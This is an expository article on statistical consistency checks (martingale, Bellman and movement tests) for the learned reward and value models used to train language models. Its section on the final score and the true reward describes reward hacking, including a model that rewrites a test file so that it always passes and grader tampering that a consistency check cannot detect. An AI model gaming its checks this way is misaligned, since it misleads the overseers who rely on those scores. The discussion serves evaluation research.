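# Temporal consistency checks for learned reward and value models

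## What reward models and value models predict about unfinished text

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, something scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For arithmetic or code, a program can check the result and supply the score. Most other requests have no such program, so developers train a second neural network, called a reward model, to score complete answers in place of human judges.

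A search procedure can use scores for unfinished answers to drop weak attempts early, and a training algorithm can use them to find the step that ruined a solution. Each of these scores is a forecast, and forecasts of the same quantity at different moments constrain one another. Suppose a model scores a half-finished proof at 0.8, but its scores one line later average 0.6 over the lines that could come next. At least one of those numbers is wrong. Temporal consistency checks detect errors of this kind without needing to know whether the proof succeeds.

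A prefix is the part of a sequence produced so far. A policy is the model or rule that chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word), step or action. A continuation is what a policy produces after a prefix until the sequence ends. The final score is the score or outcome of the complete sequence.

### How preferences become a score

The usual raw material for a reward model is a pile of paired answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which of the two a person preferred. To turn the pairs into scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is an ordinary unbounded score, gives

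P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the reward model's training loss as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

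The formula uses only the gap between the scores of two finished answers. Adding 10 to every answer's score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. In the standard design, a small extra layer converts the language model's internal state at the last token into one number. The same layer can produce a number at every earlier token, because the state at each token depends only on the text up to that point. The training loss doesn't use those earlier numbers. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, calls them noise and proposes a way to train them to be meaningful.

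### What a value model is for

A value model predicts the average final score that a stated policy would get by continuing from a given prefix. In reinforcement learning it is also called a critic, and it is mainly used for credit assignment, which means working out which decisions in a long sequence contributed to the result.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest setting, in which a language model attempts a mathematics problem and receives 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong, and nothing along the way. The value of a prefix is the probability that a continuation succeeds, which the paper estimates by sampling continuations before and after a step. In one example, the model correctly writes that sin² x = 0 when a = 0, then falsely claims that x = 0 is the only solution. That claim lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.992. In another solution,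 a correct counting step raised it by 0.430. A training algorithm that uses only the final result cannot distinguish such steps from the filler around them.

Value models learn from the same sparse results. Every prefix of an answer gets the answer's final outcome as its training target, so the correct opening of a failed solution is labeled 0, just like a prefix that contains the mistake. This works in principle because many answers have similar openings. Some of those answers end in 1 and others in 0, and the prediction that minimizes average squared error over them is their mean outcome.

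In practice, critics for large language models have worked less well. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recounts how developers found them expensive and hard to train, and moved to methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization. This method samples several answers to a prompt, compares their scores, and gives every token in an answer the same credit. Shan and Zhong's group and Wang's group are both trying to bring critics back into use.

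*Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature sometimes uses "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably. For a consistency check, the model's name matters much less than the quantity its output is supposed to predict.

### The consistency condition

A value model is correct when, for every prefix,

V(prefix) = E[final score | prefix].

The right-hand side is the average final score over all continuations, each weighted by how likely the policy is to produce it. Checking this directly requires generating and scoring many complete continuations. A one-step version follows from the tower property, by which an average of group averages, weighted by group size, equals the overall average. For example, the mean height in a school is the mean of the class means, weighted by class size.

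Here the classes are the possible next tokens. Sort all the continuations of a prefix by their first token. Within each group the average final score is, by definition, the value of the prefix extended by that token. Averaging over the groups, with the policy's own probabilities as weights, gives back the value of the original prefix:

E[final score | prefix] = E[ E[final score | next prefix] | prefix ],

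and therefore

V(prefix) = E[V(next prefix) | prefix].

A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. Nikulkov proves that prefix scores form a martingale if each one equals the expected final score, and also proves the converse. If each prefix's score is set to the expected score one token later, working backward from the final scores, then every score equals the expected final score.

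Under the martingale property, a correct score can change sharply, but it can't drift in a way that someone could have foreseen. It may drop from 0.99 to almost nothing at a blunder, as in the trigonometry example. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the same requirement to beliefs. A rational reasoner's expected future belief equals the present one, because someone who expects to become more confident already has reason to be more confident now. The reasoner's updates therefore have no predictable direction.

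Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, apply the condition to a film review read word by word. After "A touching", the predicted chance that the review is positive should equal the average of the predictions after one more word, weighted by how often each word comes next. They say that any calibrated predictor must behave this way, which is true if "calibrated" means exactly right for each prefix. The word usually means only that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and a model can meet that weaker standard without being consistent. Suppose two equally common prefixes have true chances of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that scores both at 0.5 is calibrated in the weaker sense, since half of the reviews it scores at 0.5 are positive. But if its scores are exact one word later, they rise by 0.1 on average after the first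 prefix and fall by 0.1 on average after the second, so the model is inconsistent at both.

In reinforcement learning the one-step condition is a special case of the Bellman equation, under which the value of a situation equals the expected reward at the next step plus the value of whatever situation follows:

V(now) = E[reward + γ V(next)].

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Work on language models commonly sets γ to 1 and gives no reward before the end. The reward term is then zero at every step except the last, where the final score replaces the right-hand side, and the equation reduces to the martingale condition.

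Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, give the standard definitions of what can go wrong:

- The Bellman error is the current score minus the expected next score, plus any reward received in between. It is positive when the current score is too high for what follows.
- The temporal-difference (TD) error is the same difference computed from one observed next step. Its average is the Bellman error.
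- The value error is the score minus the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues note that it is often impossible to measure.

The first definition subtracts the whole right-hand side of the Bellman equation, including the reward. Many papers, such as *TPPO*, subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number in those papers means the score went up.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy is halfway through an algebra problem, at prefix A. Half the time it goes on to factor the equation, which leads to prefix B1. The other half it multiplies everything out, which leads to B2. From B1 it reaches the right answer with probability 0.9, and from B2 with probability 0.3. The value of A is then fixed:

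V(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Suppose a model correctly scores B1 at 0.9 and B2 at 0.3, but scores A at 0.8. Its Bellman error at A is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so it fails the check. A single run would not reveal this. The TD error is −0.1 if the policy goes to B1 and +0.5 if it goes to B2, but a correct model, which scores A at 0.6, also produces errors on single runs, −0.3 for B1 and +0.3 for B2. The difference between the two models appears only in the average error, which is 0.2 for the first model and zero for the second.

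The score of 0.8 is wrong for this policy but could be right for another. Suppose further training teaches the policy to factor five times out of six, while its chances from B1 and B2 stay the same. The value of A becomes 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.8, so the model that failed now passes, even though the text at A is the same. A reward model's target doesn't depend on the policy in this way, because a finished answer is equally good whoever wrote it.

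Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the chance that a particular 8-billion-parameter model would finish a partly solved problem correctly, and compared its estimates with the results of sampled continuations. The mean squared error was 0.164. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate and told GPT-5 to infer its abilities from the partial solution. A critic built on that same 8-billion-parameter model, and trained on the policy's actual results, had an error of only 0.051. GPT-5 was surely better at mathematics, but the task was to predict whether the smaller model would succeed. An auditor therefore has to take the next steps from the policy that the score is about. Nikulkov points out that a model trained on a fixed set of answers learns values for whatever wrote them, and that reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from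 those answers.

Averaging scores in the wrong units can also produce a false alarm. Many models output log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities. In log-odds, the true values are 0.405 at A, 2.197 at B1 and −0.847 at B2. The average of the last two is 0.675, so a perfect model would look 0.27 too low at A. Adding the same constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same constant, preserves the condition, but a nonlinear transformation generally does not. An auditor has to average in the units in which the final score is defined.

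### Two readings of a process reward model

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Its score can mean that the work is correct so far, or that the work is likely to end in success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, use the name only for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and call a model that estimates future success a value model. The two judgments can easily differ. A correct first step on a very hard problem may still leave little chance of success, and an arithmetic error may not reduce that chance if the policy tends to catch it.

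A score has to satisfy the consistency condition only if it means "likely to succeed". A perfect judge of whether the text so far is correct would fail the check. For example, suppose the policy makes a mistake in its next step one time in five after a flawless prefix. The judge scores the prefix at 1, and its expected score one step later is 0.8. Both scores are correct, but the Bellman error is +0.2, the same as for the faulty model at A.

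Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) explicitly adopt the success reading in *Know What You Don't Know*, defining the quantity as the probability that a given language model, continuing from the prefix, reaches a correct answer. They note that this probability depends on the language model and on the method of generating answers, neither of which the process reward model receives as input. The most common use of these models, picking the best of several candidates, doesn't need correct probabilities. It needs only the right order, which any increasing transformation of the true probabilities preserves.

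How developers label the training data often determines which reading applies, though sometimes neither fits cleanly. In one method, human annotators mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. A cheaper method estimates a prefix's true value from rollouts, which are continuations sampled from that prefix. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers sample N continuations, count the K that reach the right answer, and train the model towards K/N. This fraction estimates the chance of success, but developers have also used it as a label for correctness. *SCAN* (2025) traces much of the noise in such labels to mistakes by the model that writes the continuations.

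Zhang and colleagues also trained on a "hard" version of the label, which counts a step as correct if any one of eight continuations succeeds. A model that learned this label perfectly would score a prefix at 1 − (1 − p)^8, where p is the true chance of success. In the example, this gives 0.999 at A, almost 1 at B1, and 0.94 at B2. The expected next score is 0.97, so the model has a Bellman error of about +0.03 even though it learned its label perfectly. The formula is concave in p, so this error is never negative. An auditor should find out what the labels measured before treating such a violation as a fault.

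### Checking scores when nobody knows the answer

The one-step check needs only the model's own scores and next steps sampled from the policy. Unlike a calibration test, it doesn't require anyone to establish which answers were right, which makes it attractive for work that people cannot grade, or cannot grade yet.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, argue that a model's predictions can be checked for consistency without knowing whether they are correct. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, whether or not the first number is right. Their chess tests include the simplest version of the one-step condition. When a player has only one legal move, there are no alternatives to average over, so the positions before and after the move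 must have the same evaluation.

When scores break the rule, the auditor can't tell which score is wrong. In the algebra example, the score is 0.8 at A and the average is 0.6 one step later. The score at A may be too high. But if the true chances were 1.0 from B1 and 0.6 from B2, the score at A would be right and both later scores would be too low. Fluri and colleagues accept that the check alone can show only that at least one output is wrong.

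### The final score and the true reward

Everything so far takes the final score as given. The designers want to measure the true reward, but a reward model or an automatic grader only approximates it. Reward hacking is getting a high score from the reward model or grader without achieving the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point of proxy reward and cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. They prove that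 if every randomised policy is allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only when one of them is constant.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment built around arithmetic puzzles, defines a single attempt as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. A model can do this by rewriting the test file so that the test always passes.

Nikulkov would ideally train prefix scores to predict the true reward, but preference data doesn't include it, so the reward model's final score is the target instead. The consistency condition also uses the final score in place of the true reward. Suppose every success from B1 in the algebra example came from tampering with the grader, and every success from B2 was honest. The chance of really solving the problem from A would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The expected final score would still be 0.6, so a value model that scored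 A at 0.6 would satisfy the condition.

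## Statistical tests that compare early scores with later ones

An auditor usually has a log of sequences, with the model's score at several stages of each one and often the final score too. Call the score at one stage p, the score at a later stage of the same sequence q, and the final score F. If the scores form a martingale, the change q − p averages zero. It still averages zero after the auditor weights the sequences by any function f of the scores up to the earlier stage:

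E[f(scores so far) × (q − p)] = 0.

Given those scores, f is a fixed number, and the expected change it multiplies is zero. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, prove an equivalent statement for data that a language model generates item by item. They also prove the converse, that the martingale property holds if the average is zero for every choice of function. Nobody can try every function, so a practical test uses one and may miss faults that another would detect.

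The log should include the final score wherever there is one. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove that repeated forecasts of a single event are each calibrated, given all the forecasts up to that point, if and only if the sequence is a martingale and the last forecast is calibrated. Their condition also requires each forecast to use all the information behind the earlier ones. A value model that reads only the latest 2,000 tokens can be calibrated at each stage and still fail a consistency test, because its later scores don't use some of the information behind its earlier ones.

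### Mean drift between stages

The simplest test averages q − p over all sequences. It needs two scores per sequence and a continuation written by the policy that the scores are about. A positive average means that the early scores were too low for what followed, and a negative one that they were too high. (The Bellman error has the opposite sign.)

In the algebra example, prefix A leads equally often to B1 (0.9) and B2 (0.3), so its score should be 0.6. The faulty model scores A at 0.8, which gives a mean drift of −0.2. The change in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average over 100 runs therefore has a standard error of 0.03, which makes the drift easy to detect.

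Opposite errors can cancel in the average change between early and later scores. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, address this problem for estimates of patients' risk that change as test results arrive. They group patients by current estimate and compute each group's mean change, or drift, d. They report the weighted mean drift, M = Σ w·d, and the weighted mean squared drift, S = Σ w·d², where w is a group's share of the patients. With two equal groups, if the low estimates rise by 0.1 on average and the high estimates fall by 0.1, M is zero and S is 0.01.

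S is positive even for a perfect model, because squaring turns the sampling noise in each group's average into a positive number. With n sequences in k groups, and changes with standard deviation s, the expected value of S for such a model is about k·s²/n. For 500 sequences, ten groups and a standard deviation of 0.3, that is 0.0018, and the auditor should compare S with this figure instead of zero. Missing sequences are the main cause of false alarms for M. If a log leaves out answers that hit a length limit, and most of those were failing, the scores of the remaining answers will rise on average. To avoid this, every sequence with an early score needs a later one.

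The gap between the two stages also affects what a test can detect. A Bellman error of 0.002 at every token is too small to notice in a single step but adds up to a drift of 0.4 over 200 tokens. Tests over long gaps therefore detect steady errors more easily, but they don't show where the errors occur. Falck and colleagues worry that a long gap also makes some failure almost inevitable. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from correct behavior at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They kept their sampled continuations short and compared each statistic with the range that a correct reference model produced under the same sampling procedure.

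### Regressing the later change on the current score

Drift that depends on the current score shows up in a regression. He and colleagues fit the line

q − p = β₀ + β₁p + error

by ordinary least squares and call the estimated slope the Martingale Score:

β₁ = Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)², where Δᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ and bars mark averages.

The test uses the same pairs of scores as the drift test, but the early scores have to vary. Under the martingale property, the slope from regressing the change Δ on the early score p should be zero. The numerator of the slope estimates their covariance, E[Δp] − E[Δ]E[p], and both terms are zero because the expected change is zero at every value of p.

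Suppose answers scored at 0.8 rise to 0.84 on average and answers scored at 0.2 fall to 0.16. The slope is 0.08/0.6, or about 0.13. A positive slope means that scores tend to move further in the direction they already lean, so the early scores were too moderate relative to the later ones. He et al. call this belief entrenchment when the scores come from a model's reasoning. A negative slope means that high scores tend to fall and low ones to rise, so the early scores were too extreme. If every score rises by the same amount, the slope is zero and the intercept β₀ captures all of the drift, so an auditor should report both the slope and the intercept.

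In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) regress the change in score on several earlier scores at once. Every coefficient should be zero. This test can detect a model that overreacts to one line and corrects itself on the next, which a regression on the current score alone may miss.

Standard errors should allow for unequal variance, because a score near 0 or 1 usually has little room to move, while a score near 0.5 can move a lot. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) simulated a perfect reasoner and used an ordinary correlation test to check whether each change predicted the next. The test was set to give false alarms 5% of the time but gave them 67% of the time. They switched to standard errors that allow for unequal variance, and a test of the Martingale Score's slope needs the same correction.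 Answers to the same prompt may also rise or fall together, in which case the auditor should treat each prompt as one independent unit.

The most common false alarm is a negative slope caused by noise in the early score, as explained in the discussion of noise below. A positive slope can also be false if the early score contains information from later in the sequence. He et al. use a second language model as a judge to read beliefs off a chain of reasoning. One of their prompts shows the judge all the steps and asks for a belief at each, considering only the current and earlier steps. Suppose the judge doesn't fully follow this instruction, and each early reading is 90% the proper early belief and 10% the later one. If the proper early beliefs and the changes from early to later beliefs both have a standard deviation of 0.2, a perfectly rational reasoner gets a slope of about +0.09. To prevent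 this, the judge should see each prefix separately.

### Prediction error as the prefix grows

A longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one, so a good model's predictions should improve as the text gets longer. The test computes the mean squared error, the average of (F − p)², at each stage and checks that it doesn't rise. Here p is the prediction at that stage and F is the final score, which the test needs for every sequence. For a reward model, F is the model's own score for the complete answer, so the test doesn't require knowing whether the answer was good.

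Foo and Chang prove an identity that gives the exact size of the improvement. For correct scores,

E[(F − p)²] − E[(F − q)²] = E[(q − p)²].

This follows from writing F − p as (F − q) + (q − p) and squaring it. The cross term averages zero because, at the later stage, q − p is already fixed and F − q has an expected value of zero. In the algebra example, where F is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected squared error is 0.24 at A and averages 0.15 one step later. The drop of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 change in the score.

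If the error rises, at least some of the later scores are wrong. A fall is weak evidence of consistency, because scores can improve and still be badly off. The model that scores A at 0.8 passes, since its error falls from 0.28 there to 0.15 one step later. It also satisfies the identity, because this fall of 0.13 equals its mean squared change. The cross term, which depends on the errors of the later scores, is zero here because those scores are exact. When the later scores are wrong, a fall larger than the mean squared change means the model was moving in the right direction but not far enough. A smaller fall means it was overshooting or moving the wrong way.

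False alarms usually come from comparing different sets of answers. The average error at token 50 includes short answers, but by token 500 only long answers remain, and their final scores may be harder to predict. If so, the average error rises even though no single prediction got worse. Carrying each finished answer's final score forward to the later stages keeps the same answers in every average.

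### Squared movement and the fall in uncertainty

When the score is a probability, its value also determines how much it should move. A score of 0.6 for a yes-or-no outcome implies a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which only later changes in the score can resolve. Augenblick and Rabin's test uses this relationship, defining movement as the sum of squared changes between successive scores, Σ(q − p)², and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a martingale, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over any stretch of the sequence.

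The proof is a line of algebra for a single step:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed when the step begins and p − q has an expected value of zero, so their product averages zero. Adding up the steps shows that expected total movement equals the expected total fall in uncertainty. If the sequence runs until the outcome is known, the final uncertainty is zero, so expected total movement equals the starting value of p(1 − p).

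The algebra example has four possible paths, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one:

| Path | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.9 → 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 |
| 0.6 → 0.9 → 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90 |
| 0.6 → 0.3 → 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |
| 0.6 → 0.3 → 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

Weighting each movement by its probability gives 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.087 + 0.063 = 0.24, which equals the starting uncertainty. For the model that scores A at 0.8, movement averages 0.28 but the starting uncertainty is 0.16. The excess of 0.12 matches the formula, which gives (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.12.

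Foster and Stine reach the same total by splitting the variance of a yes-or-no outcome into contributions from the successive changes. They also give a version for unfinished sequences, in which the movement so far plus the current p(1 − p) should equal, on average, the starting value of p(1 − p). In the example, this sum is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 at B1 and 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30 at B2, and the two average to the starting value of 0.24.

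To run the test, an auditor computes movement minus the fall in uncertainty for every one-step change and divides the average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin also report the ratio of total movement to the total fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justifies. Too much movement means scores tend to return towards 0.5, as they do when a model overreacts to each new line, while too little means they tend to drift towards 0 or 1. When the average score is near 0.5, the test weights the sequences almost as the Martingale Score does, but with the opposite sign, so entrenchment appears as too little movement.

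The factor 2p − 1 is zero at p = 0.5, so changes that start there do not affect the test's result. A model whose scores always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would be plainly inconsistent, but the test would not detect this from those changes.

False alarms arise when the data consist of many tiny changes. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will lose an election after any gaffe and has an even chance of avoiding one until the vote. If no gaffe happens, a correct forecast rises gradually from 0.5 to 1. Over thousands of small steps, the total movement is close to zero, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. Nearly every step shows slightly too little movement, so a standard test on this one sequence rejects a perfect forecaster with great confidence. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, based on simulations, using the test only when total movement in the data is at least 3. Token-by-token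 scores of one long answer are therefore not enough, but about 13 complete sequences that start at 0.6 are, because each contributes 0.24 on average, however many tokens it contains.

The test also needs a known scale. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but a reward model's score can be any number, and an auditor can't tell from a score of 2 how uncertain the final score is. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without information about scale, any sequence of expected values could be one that a perfect forecaster often produces. For such scores, expected movement equals the expected fall in the variance of the final score, which an auditor would have to estimate from rollouts. If the final score must lie between known limits a and b, expected movement from a starting score v is at most (b − v)(v − a).

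Augenblick and Rabin compared three tests on simulated reasoners with known faults, setting each test to give false alarms about 5% of the time. The table gives the share of trials in which each test detected the fault, using 100 belief sequences per trial. The second test checks whether each change in belief predicts the next one.

| Simulated fault | Mean drift | Change predicts next change | Movement |
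|---|---|---|---|
| Overreacts to new evidence | 3% | 14% | 62% |
| Underreacts to new evidence | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Discounts earlier evidence | 3% | 24% | 70% |
| Overweights earlier evidence | 10% | 87% | 100% |
| Starts at 0.6 instead of 0.5, then updates correctly | 52% | 6% | 6% |

The authors chose their test with the first four faults in mind, and they say that other tests will do better on other faults. The plain average, for example, does best on the fault in the last row, a wrong starting score followed by correct updates, which is much like the fault at A.

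### Several next steps from one prefix

Tests on logged scores can't distinguish between prefixes with the same score history. Suppose two equally common prefixes share a history ending in a score of 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 0.4. If the model's scores are exact one step later, the score rises by an average of 0.1 after the first prefix and falls by an average of 0.1 after the second. These changes cancel when the prefixes are pooled, and no function of the scores so far can separate them. To find this error, an auditor has to return to a single prefix and sample the next step repeatedly.

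The procedure is to draw k next steps from the policy, score each extended prefix, and subtract the average from the current score:

estimated Bellman error = p − (q₁ + … + qₖ)/k.

As before, a positive result means the current score is too high. The standard error is the standard deviation of the next scores divided by √k, where k is the number of samples. At prefix A, it is 0.1 for nine samples and 0.05 for 36, compared with an error of 0.2 in the faulty model. Language models also give the probability of each next token, so an auditor can avoid sampling noise by weighting the scores by these probabilities. If the ten most likely tokens have a combined probability of 99% and scores lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the other tokens changes the average by at most 0.01.

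The main source of false alarms is sampling from the wrong policy, which includes using the right model at a different temperature (a setting that controls how random its choices are). Testing many prefixes also causes false alarms, because about 50 out of 1,000 correctly scored prefixes will show a difference between early and later scores of more than two standard errors by chance.

To summarize the errors at many prefixes, it is natural to square them so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. If each prefix has only one sampled next step, this goes wrong. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact relation, which without discounting is

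E[(TD error)²] = (Bellman error)² + variance of the next score.

The correct model's TD errors at A, −0.3 and +0.3, have a mean square of 0.09, although its Bellman error is zero. The faulty model's, −0.1 and +0.5, have a mean square of 0.13, of which 0.04 is the squared Bellman error and 0.09 is variance. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) attributes the problem to the order of operations, since the average of a square is not the square of the average. The extra variance measures how much the next step reveals, not an error in the model, so ranking models by squared TD error favors uninformative ones. For example, a model that scored A, B1 and B2 all at 0.6 would have a mean squared TD error of zero at A.

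An auditor can remove the bias by drawing two independent next steps from the same prefix and multiplying their TD errors. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) describes this remedy, known as double sampling. For the faulty model, the four equally likely products are 0.01, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.25, which average 0.04, the correct value. With k samples, the auditor can square the average TD error and subtract the sample variance divided by k.

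Double sampling is usually impractical in robotics. *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) explains that it requires returning the system to exactly the same state, although drawing several actions from the policy without carrying them out is easy. Double sampling is easier in text generation because a prefix plus a given token always produces the same next prefix, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that deterministic systems don't need double sampling, but its method assumes the agent takes the best next action. A value model's score is an average over the policy's random choices, so an auditor still needs several draws. When an agent uses tools or talks to people, the replies it gets are also random, and repeating them may be impossible.

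If the log has only one next step per prefix, the auditor can use a second fitted function to estimate the squared Bellman error. *SBEED* (2017) uses the fact that x² is the largest value of 2νx − ν² over all choices of ν. The auditor trains a function ν to predict the TD error from the prefix and then averages 2ν × (TD error) − ν². For a fixed ν, this expression is linear in the TD error, so the variance of the TD error does not affect its expected value. That expected value equals the squared Bellman error if ν predicts the Bellman error exactly, and is smaller otherwise. The auditor has to compute the average on data that wasn't used to train ν, because a function that had memorized the TD errors would include all of their variance in the estimate.

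### Noise, hindsight, units and smoothness

Noise in the early score affects the regression and the movement test in different ways. Suppose the recorded score is the proper score plus an independent random error. An early score that is too high by chance makes the following change too low by the same amount, so the slope becomes

−(noise variance) / (variance of proper scores + noise variance).

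If proper scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.2 for a perfect model. Noise in the later score makes the slope estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Noise in the scores increases movement, because random jitter counts as change. Augenblick and Rabin show that noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected excess at every step. A standard deviation of 0.05 therefore adds 0.005 per step and 0.5 over 100 steps, twice the largest total that a correct score can average. The effect is much smaller with fewer steps. In a 20-step simulation, they added enough noise to spread most readings of a 0.5 belief over a range of 0.1, and movement rose by 2.2%. Their result holds whichever stages the auditor observes, so scoring once per paragraph instead of once per token reduces the problem without invalidating the test. For the regression,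 the auditor can take two readings of each early score, using one to compute the change and the other to weight it.

Flagging noise is a false alarm when the noise comes from measurement, as it does when a judge is estimating someone else's beliefs. But if a value model's own output varies at random, its scores are inconsistent and the test correctly reports that.

Another mistake is to split the data by how the sequences ended, which can make even a perfect model look biased. Among successful runs in the algebra example, a perfect model's scores average 0.6 at A, 0.75 one step later and 1 at the end. Among failed runs they average 0.6, 0.375 and 0. The model therefore appears to underrate good answers and overrate bad ones until late in the text, but its scores at A couldn't reflect which runs would succeed, and over all runs the changes cancel. Nikulkov plots bias separately for preferred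 and rejected answers, which would separate the two curves even for a perfect predictor. Auditors can safely split by anything known at the early stage, such as the prompt's topic or the current score.

Comparing scores at the same relative position, such as halfway through each answer, is a less obvious use of hindsight, because the halfway point isn't known until the answer is finished. Suppose half of a policy's answers fail and end at the first step, while the rest take two steps and succeed. A perfect model's score is 0.5 at the start and rises to 1 after a good first step. Its score at the halfway point is therefore 0.5 for failures and 1 for successes. These scores average 0.75, but only half the answers succeed, so the perfect model's scores look 0.25 too high. Comparing scores after a fixed number of tokens avoids this.

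Using log-odds (also called logits) can distort the regression as well as the one-step check. Averaging 0.9 and 0.3 in log-odds gives the equivalent of about 0.66 instead of 0.6. The distortion tends to push high scores up and low scores down, so a regression on a perfect model's log-odds can show a positive slope that looks like entrenchment. The choice of units also matters in training. Nikulkov tried two consistency losses for a method he compared with his own, one on raw scores and one on scores converted to probabilities. A model that perfectly satisfied one loss would usually fail a check in the other's units.

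Small changes in score between tokens are easy to mistake for consistency. A score that rises by 0.001 at every token climbs by 0.5 over 500 tokens, and the climb is completely predictable. Nikulkov trained reward models with a penalty on the squared change from each token to the next. At one setting, the penalty cut the mean squared change from 7.98 to 0.05, a factor of 160, but the mean squared gap between prefix scores and the final score fell only from 11.41 to 4.60.

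An auditor can test whether scores behave like a martingale by comparing the gap with the steps. In a martingale, changes at different steps are uncorrelated, so the expected squared gap to the final score equals the sum of the expected squared steps still to come. In Nikulkov's comparison, a model trained with a method called ImplicitPRM had a mean squared step of 0.02 and a mean squared gap of 56.72. Even over 1,024 tokens, the length limit in Nikulkov's training setup, squared steps of that size add up to only about 20. The rest of the squared gap must come from steps that tend to go in the same direction.

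## What a violation proves and what a pass leaves open

An auditor can measure Bellman errors but usually cares about the value error, the distance between a score and the true average final score. An exact formula connecting the two shows that a genuine violation always means some score is wrong, but that scores can be badly wrong with hardly any violation.

### Value error as a sum of Bellman errors

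Let V be the model's score, e its value error and b its Bellman error. Without discounting, and with no reward before the end,

b(now) = V(now) − E[V(next)].

Each score is the true value plus the value error. The true values satisfy the consistency condition, so they cancel in this formula and leave

b(now) = e(now) − E[e(next)].

Rearranged, e(now) = b(now) + E[e(next)]. The same equation holds at the next prefix and at every later one. Substituting it into itself n times gives

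e(now) = E[b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ₋₁] + E[eₙ],

where b₀ is the Bellman error at the current prefix, b₁ the one at the next prefix, and eₙ the value error n steps later. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the formula in this form, with the remainder eₙ written out. When the sequence ends, the final score replaces the model's prediction and the remainder is zero. So the value error at a prefix equals the expected sum of the Bellman errors from there to the end, averaged over the continuations that the policy produces.

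Fujimoto and colleagues prove the discounted version by treating the Bellman error as a reward that the policy collects at each step, which makes the value error the value function for that reward. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) expresses the same sum in terms of how often the policy visits each situation. A Bellman error of 0.5 at a prefix that only one run in a thousand reaches adds 0.0005 to the value error at the start.

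In the algebra example, the faulty model scores prefix A at 0.8 and has a Bellman error of +0.2 there. The one-step check could not determine whether that score is wrong, but the formula can, because it includes the later Bellman errors. If the model's scores of 0.9 at B1 and 0.3 at B2 are exact, the Bellman errors there are zero, the sum is 0.2, and the score at A is 0.2 too high. If the true chances at B1 and B2 are 1.0 and 0.6, the Bellman errors there are −0.1 and −0.3, which average −0.2. The sum is then zero, so the score at A is correct.

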